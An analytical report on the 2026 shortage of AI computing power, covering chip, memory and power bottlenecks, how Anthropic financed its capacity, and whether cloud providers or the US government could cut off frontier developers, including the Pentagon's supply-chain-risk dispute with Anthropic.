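Until then, a developer that wants more computing power can outbid others for it. Half of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 was about 870,000 H100-equivalents. If the number of chips running worldwide grew 2.6-fold from 16 million during 2026, owners would add about 26 million, and OpenAI could replace half its fleet with just over 3% of them.

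Getting more cloud capacity is difficult in practice because other customers have long contracts for much of the supply. Epoch AI warns that OpenAI and Anthropic may find it very difficult and expensive to keep increasing their share, though they can sometimes buy out capacity that someone else is using, as Anthropic did with xAI's Colossus.

A cloud provider that refuses to serve a developer doesn't reduce the total number of chips. If Microsoft stopped renting chips to OpenAI and rented them to Meta instead, Meta would need fewer from CoreWeave, and OpenAI could try to rent those. Contracts might delay this exchange for months. No chips would be freed for OpenAI if Microsoft left its own idle, or used them for new work of its own while everyone else's demand stayed the same.

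### Signs of shortage in 2026

If developers are outbidding other users, rental prices for AI chips should rise, and Epoch AI found in May 2026 that they had risen by about 30% that year. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, March 2026) argued that available computing power was scarce, and that Anthropic, which added $6 billion of annualised revenue in February alone, would have added more if it had had more computing power. The article also reported that on-demand prices were rising even for Nvidia's Hopper chips, which were almost two generations old. Old chips normally get cheaper as better ones arrive, so this is good evidence that customers were short of computing power in general, not just of the newest chips.

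Users noticed the shortage as well. Anthropic reduced quotas at peak hours and encouraged people to use its models at other times. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?* describes developers' complaints about usage limits and blocked third-party tools. These restrictions are weaker evidence of a shortage than prices are, because a company may also limit use to save money.

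Stanciuc (2026), in *Nadella sets a condition for the AI boom on CNN*, reported in July that Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot, was getting chips before customers of Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft might likewise "prioritize their own compute needs", as Forlini reports. Because providers decide who goes without chips, they have some power over developers even when the shortage starts with the chip makers.

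Microsoft doesn't seem to have been short of money. Bishop (2026) reports in *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B* that Azure's revenue grew 48% to $33.2 billion in the quarter to September. Microsoft's capital spending that quarter was $45.2 billion, below its forecast of more than $50 billion. Late deliveries would explain the shortfall, but so would a change in when payments were made.

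Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how many tokens the world's chips could produce. It models one of Nvidia's 72-chip racks running Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open model with a trillion parameters. Processing the user's input takes a lot of arithmetic, while the speed of generating the answer depends mostly on how fast the rack can read the model from memory. When the rack serves hundreds of users at once, it can use each read for all of them.

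After adjusting the model to fit 111 real test runs, Epoch AI estimates that a GB200 rack can generate about 400,000 tokens a second when each request has 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. By the end of 2025, Nvidia had sold about 48,000 racks of the GB200 and the faster GB300, which made up about 40% of the world's AI computing power. With requests of that size, these racks could generate about 20 billion tokens a second. With 128,000 tokens of input, as in a long coding session, they could generate only 500 million, because longer inputs require more arithmetic and more memory reading.

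Epoch AI estimated that if every software engineer who uses AI daily used it as heavily as staff at Apple or Meta, they would together need between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second. By the available measures, token use was growing about tenfold a year, while supply was growing 3.4-fold. At those rates, even a fivefold surplus would disappear in about 18 months.

These figures don't show that the world had already run out of capacity. By one estimate that Epoch AI cites, all providers together were processing about 5 billion tokens a second, including input, and the chips could have handled all of that if the requests were short or medium-length. But the estimate assumes that every chip is serving users, when OpenAI and Anthropic need a large share of theirs for research. Epoch AI also thinks Kimi K2.6 is significantly smaller than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The case for a coming shortage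 rests mainly on the growth rates. The November findings weaken that case slightly, since capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, but that is still much slower than tenfold.

### What limits the supply of new capacity

The main bottleneck in the supply chain has moved several times. CNAS (2026), a US think tank, finds that power for data centres was the most common limit in 2024 and 2025. Microsoft's Satya Nadella said the company had GPUs it couldn't plug in, according to the news site gentic.news. In 2026, chip production became the main limit. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said of the bottleneck, "Right now, again, it's chips."

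Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) finds that advanced packaging, which joins the processor to its memory on a shared piece of silicon, was the main bottleneck in chip production in late 2024 and early 2025. After TSMC expanded its packaging capacity, high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory inside the package, became the bottleneck. Epoch AI expects the memory shortage to last through 2027.

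| Input | Main suppliers | Wait in 2026 | Do the big clouds share the dependence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced processor wafers | TSMC | Years for a new factory | Yes |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC | Booked until at least mid-2027 | Yes |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | 12 to 15 months | Yes |
| Nvidia Blackwell chips | Nvidia | 36 to 52 weeks | Yes, though Google and Amazon also have their own chips |
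| Generators, transformers, turbines | Several manufacturers | Often years | Partly, since needs differ by site |
| Grid connections and permits | The local utility and authorities | Depends on the site | No |
| Loans | Many banks, insurers and funds | Months | No |

The wait times for packaging, memory and Blackwell chips come from LongYield (2026), an investor newsletter, so they are only a rough guide. Epoch AI agrees that all three memory makers had effectively sold out. Packaging may be fully booked but no longer the main bottleneck, if TSMC can package every chip for which there is enough memory. Further up the supply chain, all the big clouds also depend on ASML's lithography machines.

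AI companies can outbid other buyers for only some of these inputs. In 2024 and 2025, the four leading US chip designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD) used only about 11% of the world's most advanced processor wafers. Makers of phones and PCs used much of the rest, so AI companies could get more by paying more. High-bandwidth memory goes almost entirely into AI chips, and the same four designers bought nearly all of it in the second half of 2025. When one designer pays more for memory, it mostly takes supply from another AI company. Total supply grows only when memory makers expand production, and customers were so short of memory that they reportedly offered to pay for new SK Hynix production lines.

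Costs also suggest that memory is scarce. Epoch AI estimates that memory's share of what designers spend on chip components rose from 52% to 63% over 2024 and 2025. But newer chips also carry more memory, so higher prices explain only part of the increase.

*Counting Real AI Capacity* (Bajarin, 2026) argues that chips used to limit how fast providers could add capacity, but that the limit has since moved. In his account, a provider can't earn money from new capacity until the chips, memory, transformers, cooling, network and installation crew all reach the same site at about the same time. This is compatible with CNAS's view, because chip production can limit the world's total capacity while a late transformer delays a particular site.

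An input with a long wait isn't necessarily the binding constraint, because companies can order ahead. A company that ordered its transformers three years ago may be waiting only for chips today. A developer that suddenly has to build its own data centers hasn't ordered transformers, so the long waits hurt it more than they hurt an established cloud provider.

### Several chip vendors, one manufacturer

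Anthropic's use of chips from four designers protects it less than it seems to. TSMC makes nearly all of those chips, mostly in Taiwan, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), and they all need memory from the same three companies.

Suppose each of the four designers has a 10% chance of failing to deliver in a given year. If the failures were independent, the chance that all four fail would be 0.1⁴, or 0.01%. Now suppose that 8 of those 10 percentage points come from events that stop everyone, such as an earthquake in Taiwan. The chance that all four fail is then at least 8%, which is 800 times higher. These probabilities are invented, but treating the designers as independent would produce a large error with any similar numbers.

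Having several vendors still protects a developer if Nvidia favours someone else or if one chip design is faulty, and it can add a lot of computing power. Epoch AI found that Broadcom shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents of TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, twice as many as in the second and more than OpenAI's whole fleet at the end of 2025. But while memory is sold out, extra TPUs partly replace chips that another designer would have made. Huawei has a separate manufacturing chain, but it accounted for only about 6% of AI chips in 2025.

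Cloud providers share this weakness. Ownership of the world's AI chips is spread fairly widely, but a failure at TSMC would cut off new supply to nearly all the owners at once.

### How Anthropic went around the power shortage

The Financial Times reported on 8 November that Anthropic had agreed in late September 2026 to pay $3.4 billion for gas-fired generators with a capacity of 1.7 gigawatts, citing one person who knew about the deal (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic buys $3.4bn of gas generators, FT reports*). OnePWR Solutions, a Texas power supplier, had ordered the generators from Caterpillar about two years earlier but needed money to complete the purchase. Anthropic first planned to buy electricity from OnePWR but took over the orders and installation instead.

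After cooling and other overheads, 1.7 gigawatts could power between 1.1 and 1.4 gigawatts of computing equipment. If that equipment used Nvidia's GB200 chips, it would provide about 1.4 to 1.7 million H100-equivalents, more than Anthropic used in total at the end of 2025. This assumes that every generator runs at full output, with none in reserve.

The generators are cheap compared with the chips they could power. Lenders committed $34.5 billion to finance a little over a gigawatt of TPU systems for Anthropic, about ten times the price of the generators. A developer can therefore afford to overpay for electricity if the alternative is leaving chips idle.

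But Anthropic still has to wait for generators, because the purchase only gave it another company's place in the queue. The generators should become available over the next two years, up to four years after OnePWR ordered them, as Hong (2026) reports in *Anthropic inks $3.4 billion deal for gas-powered data centers*. Anthropic will also need gas, and it expects more competition for gas and pipeline capacity in places that allow on-site generation. Permission can be a problem too. For example, xAI faces a lawsuit over its gas turbines in Memphis. So Anthropic will depend less on an electricity utility and more on gas suppliers and local authorities, and it still needs chips.

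Anthropic has found ways around other shortages by borrowing. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt financing Anthropic's TPUs and the buildings for them. Anthropic announced the programme in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was less than $9 billion. The debt includes about $15.2 billion for five data-centre sites, whose developers already had land, permits and large power connections. In August, Macquarie (2026) announced a further venture with Anthropic and the Singaporean investor GIC to build data centres and lease them to Anthropic.

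Epoch AI concludes that money is unlikely to be the limit in the near term. The case is fairly strong, but suppliers helped Anthropic get financing. Broadcom promised to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of the TPU debt if Anthropic stopped paying, and Google gave similar support for the data centres. Investors lent another $4.5 billion without Broadcom's promise at 8.5% interest, while the largest protected part, $24 billion, carried 5.75%. At the higher rate, that $24 billion would have cost Anthropic about $660 million a year more in interest. Anthropic could have afforded that, but investors might not have lent so much without the promise, even at 8.5%.

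### Telling a cloud shortage from an upstream one

Cloud capacity is the scarce input when someone has chips but no finished data centre with the power to run them. If a finished data centre lacks chips, cloud capacity is short only because chips are, and constructing another building would not increase it.

| Measurement | If cloud capacity binds | If chip production binds |
|---|---|---|
| Chips in storage | Many | Few |
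| Powered buildings without chips | Few | Some |
| Time from a chip's delivery to its first use | Months, and growing | Weeks |
| Rent compared with the cost of chips and power | Rent rises faster | Both rise together |

Companies rarely disclose the first two, so outsiders rely more on the others. CoreWeave's installation time fell from months to weeks during 2025, which suggests that chips were the limit, at least for CoreWeave. Rents are harder to interpret because Nvidia doesn't simply sell to the highest bidder, so a favoured cloud can earn high rents from a shortage that began at TSMC.

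Utilities or turbine makers may cause an electricity shortage, but a cloud provider that has already secured its power then owns something scarce. Chips sitting in storage would show a shortage of data center sites ready to run them. To know whether power was the cause, an analyst would have to check whether finished buildings were waiting for a grid connection.

As of late 2026, most evidence suggests that the supply of chips, and especially of their memory, limits total computing capacity, while power limits capacity at particular sites. A cloud provider's advantage over a developer therefore comes mainly from already having chips and power, both of which the developer can acquire with enough money and time.

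For a developer that needs computing power this month, though, the total supply matters less than whether anyone will provide some. Anthropic made its first deal with SpaceXAI while chips were scarce worldwide. If SpaceXAI had refused, the same chips would have existed, but Anthropic would have gone without them. Comparing the developer's quotes with those of similar customers can reveal this kind of limit. The shortage is upstream if everyone has to wait a year, but the providers are holding the developer back if the others can get chips in a month and it can't.

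## Whether a provider would refuse a frontier developer

Anthropic would probably need most of a year to replace SpaceXAI, so it matters whether SpaceXAI would stop serving it. To refuse service, a provider needs a reason and either a contractual right to refuse or the willingness to break the contract. Most large providers have some reason to put pressure on OpenAI or Anthropic, but they have stronger reasons to keep serving them.

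### What the contracts allow

A take-or-pay contract mainly protects the provider. But Sean points out that Anthropic pays Google, Amazon and Microsoft only as they deliver the capacity, so a provider couldn't switch off the chips and still charge for them. Anthropic's minimum payment to Microsoft averages about $560 million a month, which Microsoft would lose by refusing.

Smaller providers risk more by refusing. According to CoreWeave's 2025 prospectus, 96% of the company's 2024 revenue came from contracts with committed spending. Customers typically paid 15 to 25% of a contract's value in advance, and CoreWeave borrowed billions of dollars against such contracts and the chips. If it broke a large contract, it could be in trouble with its lenders as well as the customer.

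Take-or-pay also makes a refusal more painful for the developer. If Amazon cut Anthropic off, Anthropic would still owe Google and Microsoft their minimums, while many of its own customers could leave at short notice. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by use. In June its customers had committed to only about $10.8 billion of future business, compared with the at least $276 billion Anthropic owes the three clouds.

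Anthropic can end its Google, Amazon or Microsoft contract if the supplier commits a material breach and doesn't fix it, according to AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion in Signed AI* (2026). It can also drop parts of the Microsoft deal that Microsoft fails to deliver. OpenAI has made no comparable public filing, and most of its contracts have no disclosed cancellation terms.

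A right to end the contract doesn't help a developer that wants to keep using the provider's services. If the provider broke the contract, the developer could sue, but courts usually award money and rarely order a company to keep performing. Amazon's standard cloud agreement also limits Amazon's liability to roughly what the customer paid over the previous 12 months. A customer as large as Anthropic has presumably negotiated better terms, but even a large payment wouldn't get it replacement chips in time.

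A provider may be able to cut off a developer without breaking their contract, because cloud contracts usually include rules on acceptable use. Under Amazon's standard terms, a customer normally gets 30 days to fix a breach before Amazon can end the contract, but Amazon can suspend service immediately if it decides that the customer has broken the rules. The customer is also responsible for what its own users do. According to Cape Fear Advisors, Anthropic estimates that 5 to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers who violated its usage policy. Those customers broke Anthropic's rules, not necessarily its cloud providers', but a provider looking for a breach might well find one among so many users.

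SpaceX can end its agreements with Anthropic even if Anthropic hasn't breached them. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in June, confirms that after the first three months either company can end the agreements on 90 days' notice. SpaceX told investors that this would let it take the capacity back for its own projects if necessary. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, wrote on X that "the short term was our request, not Anthropic's", according to *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026).

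The two companies have since amended the terms and now have two agreements. Neither side can cancel the first before January 2027 or the second before March. After those dates, either can again cancel with 90 days' notice, so Anthropic could lose the first block of capacity by early April and the second by the end of May. It would probably need much longer than three months to find a replacement. Until January, SpaceX has less freedom to leave than secondary accounts of a "90-day exit" suggest.

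The contract might also end because Anthropic leaves. Cape Fear Advisors expects Anthropic to drop SpaceX before its other suppliers, because Anthropic plans to replace its short-term capacity with its own leased chips. If the contract ends in 2027, that won't by itself be evidence that SpaceX refused to supply Anthropic.

Contracts can also settle what happens when a provider has too few chips for everyone. The clearest public example is Google's deal to rent chips from SpaceX. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *SpaceX, Adding It Up*, Google could end the deal or take fewer chips for a lower fee if SpaceX failed to deliver by a date in September 2026 or within a one-month grace period. Like Anthropic's right to drop undelivered parts of its Microsoft deal, this saves the customer money but doesn't get it chips any sooner. A developer worried about shortages would want a promise that the provider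 will serve it before other customers, or before the provider's own AI teams. Companies have blacked out much of the commercial detail in their public contracts, so outsiders can't tell how many developers have such a promise.

### Reasons to keep serving

The rent is the most obvious reason for a provider not to refuse a frontier developer, and it matters most to SpaceX. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue* that SpaceX's largest customer brought in 34.5% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, more than the US government did, and that its AI unit made its first profit that quarter. If that customer is Anthropic, as Bloomberg reports, SpaceX's dependence is about to grow. Anthropic should be paying about $9.3 billion a quarter once SpaceX delivers all the capacity. If the rest of SpaceX's revenue stayed at its third-quarter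 level of about $9.5 billion, Anthropic would account for about half of SpaceX's revenue.

SpaceX has played down this dependence. In late May, US securities regulators asked whether it should publish the Anthropic contracts, as the rules would require if its business substantially depended on them. SpaceX replied that the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers" because frontier computing was so scarce. It had an interest in saying so, and Anthropic was then due to pay only $1.25 billion a month. Google rents from SpaceX for about $920 million a month, so replacing Anthropic at the new rate of $3.1 billion would take more than three additional customers of that size. SpaceX could probably find some in the current shortage, but it might have to accept a lower price.

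Google and Amazon also own large parts of Anthropic. *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic* (Nolan, 2026) puts Google's stake at about 14%, worth roughly $135 billion at Anthropic's June valuation. That is more than the minimum Anthropic will pay Google for computing through 2033, and Google still has to cover chips and electricity out of those payments. If a refusal cut Anthropic's value by a fifth, Google would lose $27 billion on its shares, which is more than a year and a half of minimum payments.

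Amazon booked $16.8 billion of pre-tax gains on its investment in Anthropic in the first quarter of 2026, while its computing contract with Anthropic will bring in an average of $11 billion a year. Estimates in June put Amazon's stake in the mid-to-high teens as a percentage, but contracts that Anthropic published in October cap it at 12% (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). Either the earlier estimates were too high or the cap leaves out some of what Amazon holds. Even a 12% stake would have been worth about $116 billion in June.

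Microsoft has much less invested in Anthropic than in OpenAI. It committed $5 billion to Anthropic in late 2025, while OpenAI's restructuring that October left it with about 27% of OpenAI, then worth around $135 billion. These investments give Microsoft a strong reason to keep OpenAI running and a much weaker one to protect Anthropic. Nolan doesn't list SpaceX among Anthropic's major investors.

These shares don't let the providers direct Anthropic. Its prospectus describes a class of shares without votes, held mainly by "strategic business partners". The founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and an independent trust can appoint a majority of the board. So a provider that objected to something Anthropic did couldn't vote it down, and would have to use the money or computing power it supplies as leverage.

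Providers also earn money by selling the developers' models, such as Anthropic's Claude. *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic's IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (McEachran, 2026) reports that Amazon and Google handled 47% of Anthropic's sales in 2025, and that cloud providers handled 48% between January and September 2026. Anthropic's revenue for those nine months was about $33 billion, so roughly $16 billion of sales went through clouds. A provider that stopped selling Claude would lose its share of the proceeds and might annoy its own customers, some of whom would switch to a rival cloud to keep using Claude.

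But a provider in a dispute with Anthropic could remove Claude from its marketplace as well as cut off Anthropic's access to chips. Anthropic would then have to win back the marketplace customers directly, with less capacity to serve them.

### Reasons to squeeze

Google, Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceX all sell their own AI models and need chips for them. SpaceX says in its risk warnings that it needs far more AI chips than it can currently get. As chips become harder to buy, a provider is more tempted to give its own researchers the ones a competitor is renting.

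Anthropic also warns in its prospectus, according to Forlini, that Amazon, Google and Microsoft may "gain insight" into how its business works and how much computing it needs, and could use this when deciding how to compete with it. A provider sees its customer's orders long before the customer announces a model. If Anthropic doubled an order for delivery next spring, its supplier could guess that a large training run was coming and plan its own training runs accordingly.

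In January 2025, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission published *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, a report that used internal documents to study Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The developers had agreed to spend much of the money they received on their investors' clouds. The investors had obtained rights to be consulted, some control over decisions, some exclusivity, and access to sensitive technical and business information. The staff warned that such deals could make it harder for a developer to switch clouds and for other developers to get computing power.

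The report is strong evidence about what the contracts allowed, because the commission could compel companies to hand over documents. It is weaker evidence that providers would abuse their contractual rights, since the staff mostly discussed what could happen. It is also dated, because Microsoft has since given up its exclusivity with OpenAI, and Anthropic now has many more suppliers.

Politics could matter most at SpaceX. Musk has called Claude "misanthropic and evil", though SpaceX may earn $120.5 billion from Anthropic (International Business Times UK, *'Misanthropic and Evil'*, 2026). According to SpaceX's prospectus, Musk will control any matter that needs shareholder approval, including the choice of directors, so nobody else at the company could easily stop him from ending the contract. But SpaceX later agreed to much larger sales to Anthropic between May and October, which suggests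 that Musk's opinion of Claude matters less than the money, at least for now.

Providers may also worry about liability. If a developer's model helped somebody carry out a serious attack, victims might sue the provider that ran it, and the provider would be at greater legal risk if it had received warnings. But a large cloud company that cut off a rival in AI would also risk an antitrust case. The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that OpenAI's executives had considered accusing Microsoft of anticompetitive behaviour during the two companies' negotiations, even though Microsoft hadn't cut OpenAI off.

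SpaceX therefore has the best combination of power and motive to refuse Anthropic. From early 2027 it can give notice without a reason, it wants more chips, and it has no known stake in Anthropic. The main deterrent is the rent it would lose, which would matter less if another developer offered to take over the chips.

### Refusals that have happened

There seems to be no public case of a cloud provider cutting off computing power that a frontier developer was already using. The closest precedents involve other kinds of customer or, in the third row, another kind of supplier.

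| Refusal | Trigger | Notice | Customer | What the customer did next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon and Parler, January 2021 | Users' posts encouraging violence | About a day | A social network with more than ten million accounts | Sued, then returned with a smaller host after five weeks |
| Microsoft and Israel's Unit 8200, September 2025 | Press reports of mass surveillance | None known, but seven weeks after the reports | A military intelligence unit, with up to 8,000 terabytes of data | Moved its data out within days of the reports |
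| Anthropic and Windsurf, June 2025 | Reports that OpenAI was buying Windsurf | Less than five days | A start-up selling a coding tool | Bought access to Claude elsewhere and promoted Google's model |

Amazon suspended Parler's service just after supporters of President Trump attacked the US Capitol. It had sent Parler 98 examples of posts that encouraged violence, and said Parler couldn't remove such material reliably. Parler argued that its contract gave it 30 days to fix any breach, but a federal judge refused to order Amazon to restore service, partly because the contract also allowed immediate suspension. Parler told the court that at least six other large hosting companies had also turned it down. So several providers refused the same customer at about the same time without anyone ordering them to, because they were reacting to the same scandal.

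In August 2025, the Guardian and two Israeli outlets reported that Unit 8200 was using Microsoft's cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. Some Microsoft employees had already been protesting for months against the company's work for the Israeli military. Microsoft, whose terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians, found support for parts of the reports in its own business records, without reading the customer's files. It then disabled some storage and AI services for the unit but kept serving the rest of the Israeli military. The unit had already moved its data and reportedly planned to use Amazon instead, so Microsoft's refusal probably did little to stop the surveillance.

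Windsurf rented access to a model rather than chips, but its case is the best example of a refusal caused by rivalry. Anthropic cut off Windsurf at a few days' notice because it didn't want to supply a company that its largest competitor was about to own, and because it was short of computing power. It restored access after another start-up, Cognition, bought Windsurf. The case shows that suppliers in this industry are willing to cut off a small customer on short notice when a competitor is about to own it.

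None of these customers accounted for much of its provider's revenue. Parler brought in a tiny fraction of Amazon's cloud sales, and Microsoft kept most of its Israeli military business. By contrast, if SpaceX cut off Anthropic and took four months to find new tenants, it would lose $12.4 billion, or 85% of what the whole company earned in the third quarter.

A scandal could still make refusal worthwhile if keeping the developer put enough other business at risk. OpenAI brought in about 7% of Microsoft's revenue in the year to June 2026. On revenue alone, Microsoft would gain by refusing OpenAI only if it expected to lose more than 7 or 8% of its other sales by keeping it. If Microsoft could immediately rent half of OpenAI's capacity to somebody else, the threshold would fall by about half. This estimate excludes Microsoft's shares in OpenAI, which raise the threshold, and fines or lawsuits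 over the scandal, which lower it. No boycott over a customer's behaviour has come close to costing Microsoft 7% of its sales, though a disaster caused by a frontier model could be much worse than anything Parler's users did.

The size of the developer also affects what it can do after a refusal. Parler needed only ordinary servers, which a small hosting company could supply, and it was still offline for five weeks. A frontier developer refused in similar circumstances would need hundreds of thousands of AI chips, and the few companies that have them would know about the same scandal. These cases suggest that providers could refuse a frontier developer within days if they wanted to, and that other providers might follow. They are much weaker evidence about whether a provider would give up tens of billions of dollars to do so.

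An outright refusal by Google or Amazon therefore seems unlikely in the next year or two unless there is a disaster or a government order. From 2027, SpaceX is more likely to refuse than either of them. No frontier developer has yet faced even a partial refusal like Microsoft's, in which a provider disables some services and leaves others running. If a large cloud provider partially refused a frontier developer over its safety record, despite the lost income, the case for private refusals would look much stronger.

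### Pressure without a refusal

Providers have easier ways to influence a developer than refusing service. They can raise the price, deliver late or serve other customers first, and still keep most of the income.

Either company could use its right to end the contract on 90 days' notice to demand better terms. SpaceX could tell Anthropic in January that it will end the contract unless Anthropic pays 10% more. The increase would cost Anthropic about $3.7 billion a year once all the capacity was delivered, but losing the capacity before it had a replacement would probably cost it far more. Anthropic could make a similar threat if it had cheaper capacity ready and SpaceX had no other customer. The notice period therefore helps whichever company could more easily do without the other, which is usually the provider when capacity is scarce.

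A delay can do as much damage as a refusal. If a developer's computing capacity triples every year, it grows by nearly a third in three months. If all the new capacity arrived three months late, the developer would have about 24% less than planned, roughly the same loss as if a provider of a quarter of its capacity refused to serve it. If only one supplier, responsible for half of the new capacity, delivered three months late, the shortfall would be about 12%.

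A developer would also struggle to prove that a provider had caused such a delay on purpose. The provider could plausibly blame trouble raising money or late deliveries of transformers and chips. The developer would need to know whether the provider's other customers and in-house AI teams had waited as long.

Suppliers that also finance a developer have another way to pressure it. In April 2026, Google promised Anthropic up to $40 billion, of which $30 billion depends on milestones. Rijo reports that Google can tie that money to revenue targets, and that Amazon's funding depends partly on amounts of computing capacity. If Google delivered chips late and Anthropic had to turn customers away, Anthropic might miss a revenue target and lose some of the funding it needed to rent chips elsewhere. Google probably wouldn't do this deliberately, because it would damage its own investment, but Anthropic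 has to consider the possibility whenever the two disagree.

Broadcom's deal with Anthropic shows how a supplier can write a financial penalty for bad behaviour into a contract, so that it can penalise a developer without taking back any chips. Broadcom agreed to accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's debt in place of cash rent for chips. The interest rate is normally 9%, but it rises to 13% on debt issued during what the contract calls a "Breach Period". If Anthropic issued the whole amount at the higher rate, it would owe about $1.7 billion more interest in the first year, and the difference would grow each year because the interest is added to the debt.

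## Whether a government can make cloud providers refuse together

Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Oracle, CoreWeave and SpaceX are all American companies, so one US order could reach all of OpenAI's and Anthropic's main suppliers on the same day. Together with Meta, they owned about 78% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, while Chinese companies owned just over 5%. That left at most 17%, or about 3.4 million H100-equivalents, some of which belonged to smaller American companies. OpenAI alone used 1.74 million, so it would have had to rent about half of the remainder from many small owners, who mostly had other uses for it.

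An order would also remove most of a provider's reasons to keep serving a developer. The provider wouldn't lose the customer to a rival, because its rivals would have to refuse too. If the developer sued for breach of contract, the provider could answer that the law required it to refuse. US antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to boycott a customer, but companies that each obey a government order haven't made such an agreement.

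Even a small chance that the government orders all providers to refuse can matter more than the chance that they all refuse on their own. If five providers each have an independent 30% chance of refusing, the chance that all five refuse is about 0.2%. A 5% chance of a government order raises that to about 5%, more than twenty times as high.

That 5% figure is invented. The government also may not have the power to give such an order. Two disputes with Anthropic in 2026 tested how far the government's existing powers go.

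### The Pentagon's ban on doing business with Anthropic

The US military has used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts how a dispute over that use began. In autumn 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow all lawful uses of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but still refused to allow lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it didn't, he would label it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to serve the military without the restrictions.

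On 27 February, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth announced on X that from then on "no contractor, supplier, or partner that does business with the United States military" could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic."

Taken literally, this covered selling computing power to Anthropic as well as buying Claude from it. Since 2022, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle have shared a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion, and SpaceX launches military satellites. Each company would have had to choose between the military and Anthropic. Amazon and Google supplied most of Anthropic's chips at the time, so Anthropic could have lost nearly all its computing power.

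The formal designation, which Hegseth signed on 3 March, was much narrower and rested on two laws. Section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code lets the Pentagon keep a risky supplier out of its national security systems. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 gives it a similar power over what it buys. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) describes Hegseth's finding under the 2018 act as concerning the risk of procuring AI goods or services from Anthropic. Both designations therefore limited what Anthropic could sell to the military and its contractors but did not limit what it could buy.

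The big cloud companies read the designation narrowly. Gold reports in *Anthropic says the Pentagon’s supply chain risk label will have less business* that Microsoft's lawyers concluded the company could keep offering Claude to every customer except the Pentagon and keep working with Anthropic on projects unrelated to defence. Google and Amazon also said they would keep offering Anthropic's products for non-defence work. O'Brien and Toropin (2026) report in *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’* that Lockheed Martin, which makes weapons and has no comparable stake in Anthropic, said it would follow the government's direction and look for other models.

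Anthropic sued in two courts because challenges under the 2018 act must go to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended Hegseth's ban and the section 3252 designation on 26 March, and ruled both unlawful on 27 August. By then the government had conceded that no statute authorised the ban on contractors. Lin found that section 3252 was aimed at covert sabotage, and that Anthropic had only disagreed openly about contract terms. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising it.

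The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result on 25 September, upholding the designation under the 2018 act by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it performing national security tasks (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a critical analysis from a technology trade association, explains that the majority considered only what Anthropic does, not why. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress meant the law for hostile actors who use deception.

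The appeals ruling lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and keep it out of defence work, but it doesn't revive Hegseth's wider ban. The ruling may not be final. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

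### Whether Anthropic's computing power was at risk

Hegseth's post threatened Anthropic's supply of computing power for 27 days, until Lin suspended the post. There is no public sign that any provider cut or delayed the supply. The companies' replies were mostly about reselling Claude, and the published statements didn't mention chips, so their contracts are better evidence. Google, Amazon and SpaceXAI all signed new computing deals with Anthropic that spring, although the designation under the 2018 act was in force throughout.

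Money probably helped them decide. The Pentagon's cloud contract is worth at most $9 billion, split among four companies over several years, while Anthropic's contract with Amazon will bring in an average of $11 billion a year. This comparison leaves out Amazon's other military and intelligence work. But if Hegseth had forced Amazon to choose between the Pentagon and Anthropic, it isn't obvious that Amazon would have chosen the Pentagon.

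The government could also pressure providers without issuing an order. Lin noted that the Pentagon is largely free to choose its contractors, so it could enforce the ban by "quietly declining" to sign new contracts with companies that broke it. A provider that lost a bid this way would struggle to prove why. This would work best on a company with a lot of military business and little to gain from the developer. SpaceX used to fit that description, but Anthropic now apparently brings it more revenue than the US government does.

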